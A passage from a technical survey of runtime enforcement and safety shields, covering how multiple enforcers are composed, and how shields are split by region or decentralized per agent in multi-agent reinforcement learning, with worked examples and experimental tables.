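In their experiments, the split and monolithic enforcers each had performance advantages and drawbacks. Keeping the automata separate avoids building a large product automaton, as it does for shields. But once the product is built, the monolithic enforcer takes one automaton step per event, while the split enforcer takes one per property for each event. For two or three small properties, the monolithic enforcer may well be better.

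### Delays, deletions and full buffers

The result for safety properties depends on the enforcers only cutting sequences short. If a property restricts when events may happen, an enforcer can also change the times of events. *Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties* (Shankar and Pinisetty, 2023) shows that serial chains of such enforcers are not correct in general, even for safety properties.

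Suppose one property allows a valve command to take effect only between 0 and 10 seconds or between 20 and 30 seconds, and another forbids it before 15 seconds. The command arrives at 5 seconds. The first enforcer, which handles the time windows, passes it on immediately, and the second delays it to 15 seconds, which is outside both windows. Waiting until 20 seconds would have satisfied both properties. Shankar and Pinisetty give conditions on the timed automata under which a chain is correct, and an engineer can check these conditions from the form of the automata alone.

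Deleting single events can cause the same failure. Suppose one rule allows a pump to start only after its valve opens, and another forbids opening the valve at night. At night, the program sends "open valve" and then "start pump". The pump enforcer accepts both events, then the night-time enforcer deletes only "open valve", so the pump runs against a closed valve. Both rules are safety properties, so any prefix of a valid sequence is also valid, but deleting an event from the middle of a sequence doesn't leave a prefix. If the night-time enforcer runs first, it deletes "open valve", the pump enforcer then deletes "start pump", and the output satisfies both rules.

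Enforcers also need memory for the events they hold back. The theory usually assumes an unlimited buffer, which Shankar and colleagues call unrealistic. In *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement*, they let the user limit the buffer's size, and the enforcer must decide which events to discard when the buffer is full. One option is to discard events that took the automaton around a loop, because the automaton would have reached the same state without them. The output is then no longer a prefix of the input, so the enforcer can only satisfy a weaker form of transparency.

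Enforcing several properties together can require more memory than their separate enforcers use. The pairs enforcer never holds more than one event, and the triples enforcer never holds more than two. A correct combination releases events in groups of six, so it must hold up to five. Discarding events also becomes harder, because removing two events leaves the pairs automaton in the same state but changes the state of the triples automaton.

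In *Bounded Compositional Runtime Enforcement*, Shankar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2025) study serial chains in which every enforcer has a limited buffer. Each enforcer delays events while its property can still be satisfied, and deletes them if it never can be. They examine which regular, safety and co-safety properties these chains can enforce. For properties that can't be enforced serially in general, they identify conditions on the automata under which certain groups still can be.

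### Correcting a program within one tick

Many controllers can't wait for a buffer to empty. A synchronous reactive program, such as the control software of a pacemaker or an industrial plant, runs continuously in steps called ticks. In each tick it reads its inputs, computes its outputs and sends them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes enforcers for timed automata as often inadequate for reactive systems.

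*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) describes an enforcer for safety properties that edits events instead of delaying them. The enforcer must release exactly one event for every event it receives, a condition called instantaneity. A further condition, causality, fixes the order in which it works within each tick. It first edits the inputs if necessary and passes them to the program, then reads the program's outputs and edits those if necessary before they reach the environment.

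In one of their examples, the program has inputs A and B and an output R. B must not occur together with A or with R. If both inputs arrive, the enforcer can drop A, B or both. If it keeps B and the program then emits R, the enforcer must turn R off. Two independent enforcers, one for inputs and one for outputs, couldn't guarantee this property, because the output enforcer wouldn't know whether B had occurred. Editing an input changes only what the program reads, so if B comes from a sensor that detects a person near a machine, the person is still there after the enforcer drops B.

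If transparency only forbade edits while the whole original sequence satisfied the property, a single violation would allow the enforcer to change every later event. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues therefore use a stronger rule, which requires the enforcer to leave a new event unchanged if it is acceptable after the corrected history. In their implementation, the enforcer added little execution time, and proportionally less for larger programs.

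### Why edits need sets of acceptable values

When enforcers replace values, one can undo another's repair, a problem that delaying enforcers avoid. Suppose a program has two outputs, A and B, and must satisfy two properties, "A implies B" and "not B". The program emits A=1 and B=0, which violates the implication, so the implication enforcer sets B=1. The next enforcer in the chain, for "not B", resets B to 0, and the final output is again A=1, B=0.

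Both are safety properties, so chaining can fail even when the properties are prefix-closed. Reversing the chain doesn't help, because the enforcer for "not B" accepts the original output and the implication enforcer may then set B=1, violating "not B". The table shows that an output satisfying both properties was always available.

| Output | "A implies B" accepts | "Not B" accepts | Both accept |
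|---|---|---|---|
| A=0, B=0 | yes | yes | yes |
| A=0, B=1 | yes | no | no |
| A=1, B=0 | no | yes | no |
| A=1, B=1 | yes | no | no |

The implication enforcer could have turned A off instead of turning B on. Both repairs change one value, so neither was preferable, but choosing one discarded the information that the next enforcer needed.

The remedy is to delay the choice until every enforcer has run. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues define edit functions that return every acceptable input or output, from which their enforcer then picks one. In a chain, each enforcer can pass on the whole set instead. The implication enforcer passes on three outputs, and the next enforcer deletes the two with B=1, which leaves A=0, B=0. A final component chooses from the remaining values, keeping the program's own output if it is among them. As with component shields and their masks, the order of the enforcers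 no longer matters because the result is an intersection, and every enforcer must track the value the final component chooses.

Inputs need an extra check because the enforcers choose them before the program has produced its outputs. Suppose one property requires output R whenever input A occurs, and another forbids R whenever A occurs. Each enforcer accepts A=1 because some output would satisfy its own property, so A=1 remains after the enforcers intersect their lists of acceptable inputs. But once the program has read A=1, one enforcer accepts only R=1 and the other only R=0. The only way to satisfy both properties is to change the input to A=0. The enforcers must therefore keep an input only if there is at least one output they all accept. Even then, a choice that is harmless now may leave them with no choice they all accept in a later tick, as happened with the drone's shields at the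 ridge.

When several values remain, the best one still has to be chosen. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*, point out that earlier work gave no guidance on this. The first stage of their pipeline passes on a set of candidate event sequences so that the choice can be made later. This choice can matter a great deal in a physical system. For example, turning off a heater and turning on its fan may both satisfy a temperature rule, but only one lets production continue.

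### Rechecking the final action

If the system can wait, it can instead apply the repairs first and then check the result against every property. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies this for software agents that take business actions such as reordering stock. One check replaces faulty data, another scales orders down to fit a budget, and a third limits the value of the agent's orders.

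Suppose a faulty record gives a unit cost of $1 instead of $10, the agent orders 100 units, and the budget is $500. If the budget check runs first, the order appears to cost $100 and passes. The data check then corrects the cost, and the order goes out at $1,000. If the data check runs first, the budget check cuts the order to 50 units, which cost $500. Besanson ran the actual repair functions in both sequences on a grid of 243 cases, and the results differed in 86.

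Besanson's protocol corrects the data, recalculates every value that depends on it, scales the order down if necessary, and then reruns all the checks on the final action. The system executes the action only if no check blocks it, so the executed action is guaranteed to pass every check, provided that the repairs stop after a bounded number of steps and nothing relevant changes between the last check and execution. The protocol covers the two repairs that Besanson implemented. With three or more repairs, one may make another necessary again, and Besanson leaves open whether the process always ends.

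Rechecking would also detect the bad output A=1, B=0, but it wouldn't find A=0, B=0. An order for stock can wait for a person to review it, whereas a synchronous program has to send some output in the same tick. Sets of acceptable values therefore suit synchronous systems better, as long as the sets are small enough to compute in time.

### Many policies on one device

Security policies tend to accumulate because engineers add new ones as attackers find new methods. *Incremental Security Enforcement for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Panda, Baird and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for adding policies to a physical system one at a time. In a case study of a drone swarm, compile time, compiled size and execution time all grew linearly with the number of policies, while the monolithic version ran into state explosion.

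Software enforcers can themselves be attacked. *Scalable Security Enforcement for Cyber Physical Systems* (Baird, Panda and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds the enforcers into hardware, where they run in parallel. The policies were tested against a set of attacks on a 3D printer. The number of logic elements and registers grew linearly with the number of policies, whereas the conventional monolithic approach leads to exponential growth in states. The parallel circuits could also run at higher clock frequencies than existing serial designs, presumably because a signal in a serial chain must pass through one enforcer after another.

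These measurements concern the enforcers' size and speed. Finding conflicts between the policies in advance still requires a reachability check on their joint states, as it does for shields.

Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, report that existing methods relied on priorities and heuristics to resolve conflicts between enforcers, and that the combined effect of several enforcers can be hard to predict. Shankar, Pinisetty and Jéron (2025), in *Property Grouping and Context-Aware Runtime Enforcement*, also treat some properties as more important than others, but build this into the design. They sort properties into categories by how critical and how compatible they are, and use a different enforcement strategy for each category.

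For a 3D printer, the temperature limit might always apply, while a print-quality rule, like a lower-ranked shield, applies only if it leaves at least one acceptable output. Grouping properties can also save computation. If the enforcers only cut sequences short, untimed safety properties can share a simple serial chain, and the engineer can use the parallel scheme with equal outputs only for the properties that need it.

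## Dividing the state space into regions with a shield each

Two robots can collide only if they are in the same part of a building, so an engineer can divide the floor into regions and compute a shield for each one instead of a single shield for the whole fleet. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues introduced these factored shields for learning agents. Each shield handles the agents in its region, and agents switch shields when they enter another region.

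The saving depends on how many agents each shield must handle. Suppose a region has nine cells and its shield handles two robots. Each robot is in one of the nine cells or outside the region, so the shield has 10² = 100 states. About a dozen such shields cover a floor of 100 cells, on which ten robots have 10²⁰ joint states. But each additional robot multiplies a shield's states by ten, so a shield that handles all ten robots has 10¹⁰ states. Brorholt and colleagues object that the method saves little unless very few agents ever interact.

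### Crossing a border

At each step, every agent proposes an action, and the algorithm runs in three phases. It first assigns each agent to the shield for its current region. If an agent's action would take it across a border, the algorithm also assigns the agent to the shield on the other side and turns the action into two requests, "leave" for the old region and "join" for the new one.

Each shield then checks the actions and requests of all its agents together and replaces unsafe ones with a default action such as "stay". In the last phase, an agent crosses the border only if one shield accepts its "leave" and the other accepts its "join". Otherwise it takes the default action, and the learning algorithm receives a penalty.

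In the six-cell corridor from the first section, shield 1 covers cells 1 to 3 and shield 2 covers cells 4 to 6. The table shows what happens when two robots, A and B, meet near the border.

| Positions | Proposed moves | Shield 1 | Shield 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in 3, B in 4 | A stays, B moves left | refuses B's "join" | accepts B's "leave" | both stay |
| A in 3, B in 4 | both move left | accepts both | accepts B's "leave" | both move |
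| A in 3, B in 4 | A moves right, B moves left | refuses B's "join" | refuses A's "join" | both stay |
| A in 4, B in 5 | both move left | accepts A's "join" | makes B stay | only A moves |

The first row is an example from ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. B would collide with A in cell 3, so shield 1 rejects the request. Shield 2 allows B to leave, but B stays in cell 4 because it cannot enter cell 3.

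In the last row, a monolithic shield would let both robots move, because A vacates cell 4 as B enters it. Shield 2 instead makes B wait one step, because shield 1 might refuse A's "join" and leave A in cell 4, even though in this case it accepts. A line of robots loses time this way at each border it crosses.

### Why the regions together are safe

If no agent crosses a border, each shield keeps its own region safe, and every agent is in some region. If an agent crosses and both shields allow the move, the move is safe on both sides. If either shield blocks the move, the agent takes the default action in its old region, which that region's shield already accounts for.

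This argument depends on a default action that is safe whenever a request fails. "Stay" works for robots that can stop at once, but aircraft need a different default. *Decentralized Control Synthesis for Air Traffic Management in Urban Air Mobility* (Bharadwaj, Carr and colleagues, 2021) divides the airspace over a city into sectors, each with its own controller. A controller can make an incoming aircraft loiter where its sector overlaps the one the aircraft is leaving. Aircraft can't loiter indefinitely because they run out of energy, so each controller must also guarantee an upper limit on delays.

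Each region's safety game must model "leave" as a request that may fail. This also prevents the swap in the third row of the table. Shield 1 must account for the possibility that A stays in cell 3, so it can't let B in, and shield 2 blocks A for the same reason.

The engineer must also cap the number of agents in each region, because the shield's list of joint actions has to be fixed before the agents start learning. The game covers any combination of agents up to the cap, so nobody has to recompute the shield when different agents arrive. A full region has to refuse requests to join.

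The requirement must also be one that each shield can check within its own region. Suppose robots must keep one empty cell between them. Robots in cells 3 and 4 break this rule, but shield 1 tracks only the robot in cell 3 and shield 2 only the one in cell 4. To catch the violation, the regions would have to overlap, or each shield would have to observe a strip beyond its border. A rule such as "at most five robots may move at once" applies across all regions and needs its own shield.

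Neighbouring shields also have to exchange their answers within every step, unlike the shields without communication in the next section.

### What regional shields cost in the experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the method on four grid maps, each with two agents and regions of three by three cells. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which agents learn separately except where they need to take account of one another. An agent earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The table gives averages after 1,000 training episodes.

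| Map | Reward, no shield | Reward, centralized shield | Reward, factored shields | Steps, centralized shield | Steps, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Agents never collided with either kind of shield, whereas unshielded agents still collided occasionally on every map. Factored shields reduced reward only slightly on three maps, but by almost half on the MIT map. Waiting at borders, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest can lead to worse policies, can't explain most of this loss, because the agents took only 1.6 more steps on average, lowering the reward by less than two points. The rest probably came from other penalties, such as those for hitting walls.

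They also tested two navigation tasks with four agents, for which they couldn't compute a centralized shield. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the "cross" task and about 14,419 times in the "antipodal" task, or roughly seven collisions for every ten episodes in the latter. Agents with factored shields had no collisions in either task.

Rewards were similar with and without shields in the cross task, but unshielded agents earned more in the antipodal task. The penalty for a collision was only one point, which may have been too small to discourage collisions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew all the regions by hand, using what they knew about each problem, and left automatic methods for later work.

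### Shields that merge and split

A robot often waits at a border only because neither shield has complete information. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) therefore removes fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next $k$ steps. The program merges agents' shields when the agents come close together and splits the merged shield when they move apart. A merged shield checks all its agents' moves together, so it would let both robots in the last row of the corridor table move.

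On grid maps, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps. Dynamic shields also work in unbounded spaces, which an engineer can't divide into regions in advance. In two such tasks with 12 agents, dynamic shields prevented all collisions, while agents trained only with penalties for unsafe behaviour averaged between 26 and 44 collisions.

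However, if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a centralized shield. The program then has to solve a large game while the agents are moving. Xiao and colleagues look only $k$ steps ahead to keep this manageable, but they have not analysed how the running time grows.

Brorholt and colleagues object that a lookahead of $k$ steps does not guarantee safety forever. In the loading platform example, suppose the program builds a shield at the dock with $k = 10$ and uses it for ten steps. The cart waits for eight steps, then drives forward onto the floor and forward again onto the ramp. The shield permits this because the cart is still safe after ten steps. The program then builds a new shield, but on the ramp the brake may fail twice in a row, so no action is safe for the next ten steps. A larger $k$ doesn't help, because the cart can wait longer.

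Xiao and colleagues prove that every step is safe, but their proof assumes that each new shield starts from a state in which it can still win. One remedy is to require each plan of $k$ steps to end in a state from which the agents can stay safe forever, such as a standstill with nobody approaching. Robots that can stop within one step always have such a state nearby, which may be why the grid experiments had no collisions.

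In a final experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the agents' brake and had the program learn the dynamics from data. The agents then stayed safe in more than 90% of steps, down from 100%. Either change could have caused the collisions, since errors in a learned model can also undermine the guarantee.

### Passing goals from room to room

Dividing the state space into regions can save even more when a robot can't observe its exact position, because the shield then has to track sets of possible states. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, study a single robot that must reach a goal with probability 1 and never hit an obstacle. They divide its map into rooms and build a submodel of each. A submodel contains the room's cells and its exits, which are the cells outside the room that the robot can reach from inside it in one move. The robot may overshoot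 by one cell, so a room with nine cells has four exits. The submodel doesn't represent what happens beyond the exits.

Most rooms don't contain the goal, so they need a local goal. The algorithm starts in the room with the real goal and computes the positions from which the robot can reach it safely. Any exit of a neighbouring room that leads to one of these positions becomes a goal for that neighbour. The algorithm then solves the neighbour, passes the result to the rooms next to it, and solves a room again whenever its set of goals grows. When no set of goals grows any more, the union of the rooms' winning regions is a winning region of the full model.

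This winning region may be smaller than the monolithic one. In an example by Sheng and colleagues, a row has cells 1 to 3 in the left room and cells 4 to 6 in the right room, with obstacles in cell 6 and below cell 4. Each move takes the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. From cell 4, the robot can't go right because it might overshoot into cell 6, and it can't go down because of the other obstacle.

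But the robot can go back to the left room and try again. Moving right from cell 3 takes it to cell 4 or, if it overshoots, to cell 5, from which it can safely continue to the goal. If it keeps trying, it reaches cell 5 with probability 1, so the monolithic winning region includes cell 4.

The room-by-room algorithm excludes it. The algorithm can accept cell 4 in the right room only if it has already accepted cells 2 and 3 in the left room, to which the robot would retreat. But it can accept those cells only if it has already accepted cell 4, so it accepts none of the three. Moving the border so that cells 2 to 5 belong to one room would probably solve this, because the robot could then retreat and try again without leaving the room.

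Within a one-hour limit, Sheng and colleagues computed centralized shields for models with up to 4,157 states and factored shields for models with up to 1.2 million states. The planner estimates where the robot might be from a finite sample of states, so the guarantee also depends on the sample being large enough to include every dangerous possibility.

### Learning with shields built from submodels

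Carr and colleagues use similar submodels to shield reinforcement learning agents. Each submodel tracks the positions in its region where the agent might be. If the agent may be in either of two regions, each region's shield determines which actions are safe for the possible positions there, and the agent chooses an action that both shields allow. To reach a distant goal, the algorithm builds a graph of connected regions. In each region that doesn't contain the goal, it sets the exits leading towards the goal as local goals.

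They prove that if the submodels cover every state and include every possible starting state, no sequence of allowed actions leads to an unsafe state. The proof does not show that an allowed action always exists. Suppose an agent might be on either side of a doorway, and only "up" avoids a trap on the left while only "down" avoids one on the right. The lists of allowed actions for the two sides then have no action in common. A monolithic shield would have stopped the agent from getting into this situation, but each submodel covers only its own side of the doorway.

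An exit can also lead to a cell from which the agent can't avoid a trap. The submodel the agent is leaving ends at that cell and treats it as safe unless the cell itself is a trap. Users of Carr and colleagues' method should therefore run a reachability check for empty lists, as with shields for separate requirements. Sheng and colleagues avoid this problem by turning an exit into a goal only after the next room has accepted it.

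Carr and colleagues report that their method keeps agents safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods can handle. They tested four tasks, using the same synthesis tool with and without splitting the state space. For two of the tasks, a maze with traps and a rover that must refuel, they divided the map into four quadrants. For the other two, in which the agent evades or intercepts another robot, they used 16 submodels, one for each combination of quadrants the agent and the other robot could be in. The table compares the largest models for which each method computed a shield in their published results.

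| Task | States, solved whole | States, solved in parts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 257 | 401 | 1.6 |
| Refuelling | 1,201 | 4,609 | 3.8 |
| Interception | 9,690 | 49,235 | 5.1 |
| Evasion | 10,368 | full model too large to build | unknown |

These ratios are far below one hundred. For the evasion task, the largest grid was twice as wide as the largest one solved without being divided, so it has about 16 times as many combinations of positions for the two robots. The reported gain may refer to the number of sets of possible states, which grows much faster than the number of states. The state counts are a better guide to how large a map the method can handle. Sheng and colleagues' results show a gain of more than a hundredfold in states, but on a different task, in which a robot samples rocks.

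Agents with a monolithic shield or component shields never violated the safety requirement, while unshielded agents violated it 3,153 times on average during training. Splitting made learning somewhat slower. Agents completed 90% of training runs successfully with a monolithic shield, 75% with component shields and 25% without a shield. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs.

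### Where to draw the borders

Borders between regions cause the fewest problems where few agents cross them and those agents seldom meet. A busy doorway should therefore lie well inside a region, so that a single shield can coordinate the agents on both sides. If the border runs through the doorway, two shields must approve every crossing at the point where agents are most likely to block one another.

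Larger regions reduce the number of crossings, but their shields can quickly become too large. A six-by-six region with a cap of two agents has 37² = 1,369 combinations of positions. But it has four times the area of a three-by-three region with the same cap, so at the same traffic density it needs a cap of eight, which gives about 3.5 trillion combinations. Very small regions are also inefficient, because exits make up much of each submodel.

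Carr and colleagues suggest finding regions automatically by looking for parts of the transition graph with few connections between them, but they haven't tested this. The graph shows where agents can go but not how often they go there, so a narrow passage that looks like an ideal border may also be the busiest place on the map. Records of actual traffic would therefore be a useful addition.

Crowding at a border suggests that the border is in the wrong place. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' airspace example, loitering aircraft can delay others that are only passing through the sector. Agents can also block one another permanently. Suppose four full regions meet at a corner, and one robot in each needs to move clockwise into the next. Each shield blocks the incoming robot because its own robot might not leave. All four robots therefore wait forever, although a monolithic shield could let them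 move at the same time.

Nothing unsafe happens in this case, so counting collisions would not reveal the problem. More useful measurements are how often each shield refuses a request to join, how long agents wait at each border and how often each region is full. If one border accounts for most of the refusals, the engineer can merge the regions on either side and recompute the shield. If the merged shield is still small enough to compute and the queue disappears, the border was unnecessary. If the queue remains, the passage itself is probably too narrow for the traffic.

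## Turning a joint shield into independent shields for each agent

Regional shields have to exchange answers at every step, so they can't be used without a working radio link between the agents. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis remove the need for communication by computing a centralized shield for all the agents, then splitting it into one shield per agent before deployment.

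### What an agent must be able to work out alone

A centralized shield lists the joint actions that are allowed in the current state. An agent that can't communicate may be unable to use this list. For example, if a rule requires an even number of agents to choose a certain action, whether one agent may choose it depends on how many others do.

The agents can choose independently if the allowed joint actions form a Cartesian set, which means that

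$$A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n,$$

where $A_i$ is a set of actions for agent $i$. Each agent can then pick any action from its own set, and the resulting joint action is allowed whatever the others pick.

Agents must also track the shield's internal state, which may depend on actions they can't observe. Melcer and colleagues assume that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information at each step, such as the relative positions of two robots, and call this information a label. A shield is unambiguous if its current state and the next label always determine its next state, whichever allowed joint action the agents take.

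Suppose several agents each control a valve and observe only the flow of water, which sometimes stops even when a valve is open. If no water flows through a valve, the other agents can't tell whether it is open or closed. A shield that limits how often valves may switch is therefore ambiguous, because it needs different states for these two cases.

### Growing each agent's set of actions

One way to obtain a Cartesian set is to allow each agent only the actions that are safe whatever the other agents do. In the example from the first section, two agents at position 0 can each stay (action 0) or move to position 1 (action 1), and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. Action 1 fails this test for both agents because the other agent might also choose it. Only (0,0) remains, although (1,0) and (0,1) are also safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*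 points out that the test removes the best option if the team earns the most from (1,0). For two agents under the even-number rule, the test leaves no actions.

Melcer and colleagues' greedy algorithm allows more actions because it takes into account what the other agents' shields already forbid. For each shield state and label, it picks any allowed joint action and starts each agent's set of allowed actions with that agent's part. It then goes through the agents in turn and adds each of their other actions to the set only if every combination with actions from the other agents' current sets is allowed and the next shield state stays unambiguous.

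| Step | New joint actions | Decision | Agent 1's set | Agent 2's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) | accept | {0} | {0} |
| Try action 1 for agent 1 | (1,0) | accept | {0, 1} | {0} |
| Try action 1 for agent 2 | (0,1) and (1,1) | reject, because (1,1) is unsafe | {0, 1} | {0} |

Agent 1 now has the right of way. It may stay or move, and agent 2 must stay either way. In *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, Melcer (2025) compares this to a stop sign, where drivers know who goes first without discussing it.

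The algorithm may also reject a safe action because allowing it would make the shield ambiguous. If the starting action keeps a valve open, adding "close" could lead to a different shield state that also produces the label "no flow". The algorithm then leaves "close" out, and the agent has to keep the valve open in the current state.

Finally, the algorithm builds a separate automaton for each agent, which reads the labels, tracks the shield state and lists that agent's allowed actions. Melcer and colleagues prove that these shields together enforce the original requirement and always leave every agent an action. The algorithm starts the agents' action sets from an allowed joint action and adds an action only if every new combination is allowed, so no set is ever empty and no combination of actions from the sets is forbidden.

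The proof assumes that the environment lets the agents take any joint action in any state. Suppose instead that only the joint actions (0,1) and (1,0) are safe, the environment permits just one of them at a time, and the agents can't observe which. A centralized shield can allow both, but independent shields that allow both would also allow the unsafe (0,0) and (1,1).

### How the order and the starting action change the result

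If the algorithm tries agent 2 first, agent 2 gets the right of way, and the agents can use (0,1) but not (1,0). The starting action can override this order. If the algorithm starts from (1,0), agent 1 gets the right of way even when agent 2 comes first, because adding action 1 for agent 2 would allow (1,1).

The starting action can matter much more in other cases. Suppose two robots carry a flexible load and must either both stop or both move, each at any of three speeds. The centralized shield allows ten joint actions, one with both robots stopped and nine with both moving. If the algorithm starts with both stopped, it can't add a moving speed for either robot, because that robot could then move while the other is stopped, so the robots can never move from this state. If it starts with both moving, it keeps all nine combinations of speeds. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially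 Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing the largest Cartesian set instead of growing one from an arbitrary start.

Melcer and colleagues suggest randomizing the order of the agents for each state, so that the same agent doesn't always have to give way. This happens before deployment, so the agents' shields all reflect the same order.

If the centralized shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous, the algorithm accepts every action in every $A_i$. The independent shields then allow exactly what the centralized shield allows, so they are maximally permissive. In other cases, Melcer uses "maximally permissive" in a weaker sense, meaning that adding another individual action to any agent's set would break the safety requirement. The algorithm ensures this because the sets only grow, so a combination that rules out an action early on still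 rules it out at the end. But the two robots that can never move also meet this condition, so it doesn't guarantee that a shield is useful.

### Tests on grid maps

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used for regional shields, with almost the same scoring. Two agents had to reach their goals without colliding or passing through each other. Each agent learned separately for 2.5 million steps, and the researchers repeated every configuration ten times.

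The labels recorded only the agents' relative positions, so one shield worked for all four maps. Computing the centralized shield took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. The split reduced the average number of allowed joint actions only slightly, from 23.30 to 22.07. The table gives the average reward after training, and its last column counts collisions in 100 test episodes without a shield. Agents with either kind of shield had no collisions.

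| Map and starting positions | Centralized shield | Independent shields | No shield | Collisions, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, fixed | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| MIT, fixed | 72.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Pentagon, fixed | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| SUNY, fixed | 83.3 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0 |
| ISR, random | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| MIT, random | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon, random | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
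| SUNY, random | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, Tripakis and Amato (2024) report thousands of collisions during training without a shield and none with one. Unshielded agents seldom collided by the end of training, so the shields helped mainly before then.

With random starts, agents with independent shields earned less reward than agents with a centralized shield on the Pentagon and SUNY maps, by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Melcer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither kind of shield consistently leads to more reward. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) repeated the experiment with 50 runs and a score that discounts later rewards. The gap on SUNY disappeared, but on Pentagon the original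 method for splitting the shield still scored 32.4, against 39.6 for the centralized shield. Splitting the shield therefore probably lowers reward on that map.

### Tests with momentum

In a second task, two particles move on a grid with momentum, so each new move adds to the previous one. They must not collide or get more than 10 units apart in either dimension. In one version the agents observe relative positions and velocities, and in the other only positions. The shields use only positions in both versions and infer velocity from changes in position. The table again shows average rewards, with violations per 100 test episodes in the last column.

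| Agents observe | Start | Centralized shield | Independent shields | No shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positions and velocities | fixed | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 3.0 |
| positions and velocities | random | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| positions only | fixed | 70.9 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 34.3 |
| positions only | random | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

An agent that observes only positions and has no memory can't tell how fast it is approaching the other particle. Without a shield, such agents broke the rules more than once per episode from random starts. They never broke them with either kind of shield, because the shield has memory.

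Surprisingly, independent shields beat the centralized shield here even though they allow fewer actions. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a centralized shield can seem erratic to a learning agent because it may allow or block the same action depending on what other agents do. Independent shields are more consistent. However, their advantage from random starts did not recur in the later experiments (26.0 against 29.7 for the centralized shield), so it may depend on the training and scoring methods.

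Agents trained with shields also came to rely on them. When the experimenters removed the independent shields after training, agents that observed only positions committed about 235 violations per 100 episodes from random starts, roughly twice as many as agents trained without shields.

### What the split does not solve

With this method, the agents don't need to communicate, but it still requires a large computation to produce the centralized shield first. Even with only two agents, that shield had 71,130 states for the grid maps and 170,348 for the particles before duplicate and unreachable states were removed. The splitting algorithm takes time proportional to the number of pairs of shield states and labels, so a faster way to compute the centralized shield would make the method practical for larger systems.

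All agents must also observe the same labels. If one robot misjudges the other's position, the two may track different shield states and choose from sets of actions meant for different states. In the two-agent example, both might then conclude that they have the right of way and move to position 1 at the same time. The same can happen if one agent ignores its shield, so the model has to treat people and uncontrolled vehicles as part of the environment.

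The theorem of Melcer and colleagues guarantees only that the independent shields enforce what the centralized shield enforces, so any mistake in the model also carries over to the independent shields. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their own models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before getting accurate ones.

### Agents with different observations

The 2024 method drops the assumption of shared labels. Each agent's shield maps that agent's observation to a set of actions. In every reachable state, these sets must combine into a non-empty set of joint actions that the centralized shield allows.

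Such shields are hard to find by reasoning about one agent at a time. Melcer gives an example in which agent 1 knows that the system is in state A or C. If it is in A, agent 2 thinks it could be in A or B. Agent 1 knows that B is impossible, but agent 2 must still consider what agent 1 would do in B, so agent 1 has to consider that too. This chain of beliefs about beliefs can become unmanageable. The 2024 method avoids it by choosing a split for every state in advance, so that all the choices are compatible.

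For example, suppose the agents must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 can't.

| Plan | Agent 1, "same" state | Agent 1, "different" state | Agent 2, "same" state | Agent 2, "different" state | Can agent 2 follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always picks 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Agent 2 always picks 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

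A simple algorithm would pick an arbitrary split for each state and then intersect each agent's sets over the states that agent cannot tell apart. If it picked the first plan, agent 2 would have no action left. Trying every combination of splits would take too long, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

Melcer and colleagues instead list all the maximal splits for each state and choose among them with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. To list the splits, the algorithm starts by allowing every action. For each unsafe joint action, it creates alternatives that each remove one agent's part of that action. In the example where only (1,1) is unsafe, this gives two splits, {0} × {0, 1} and {0, 1} × {0}.

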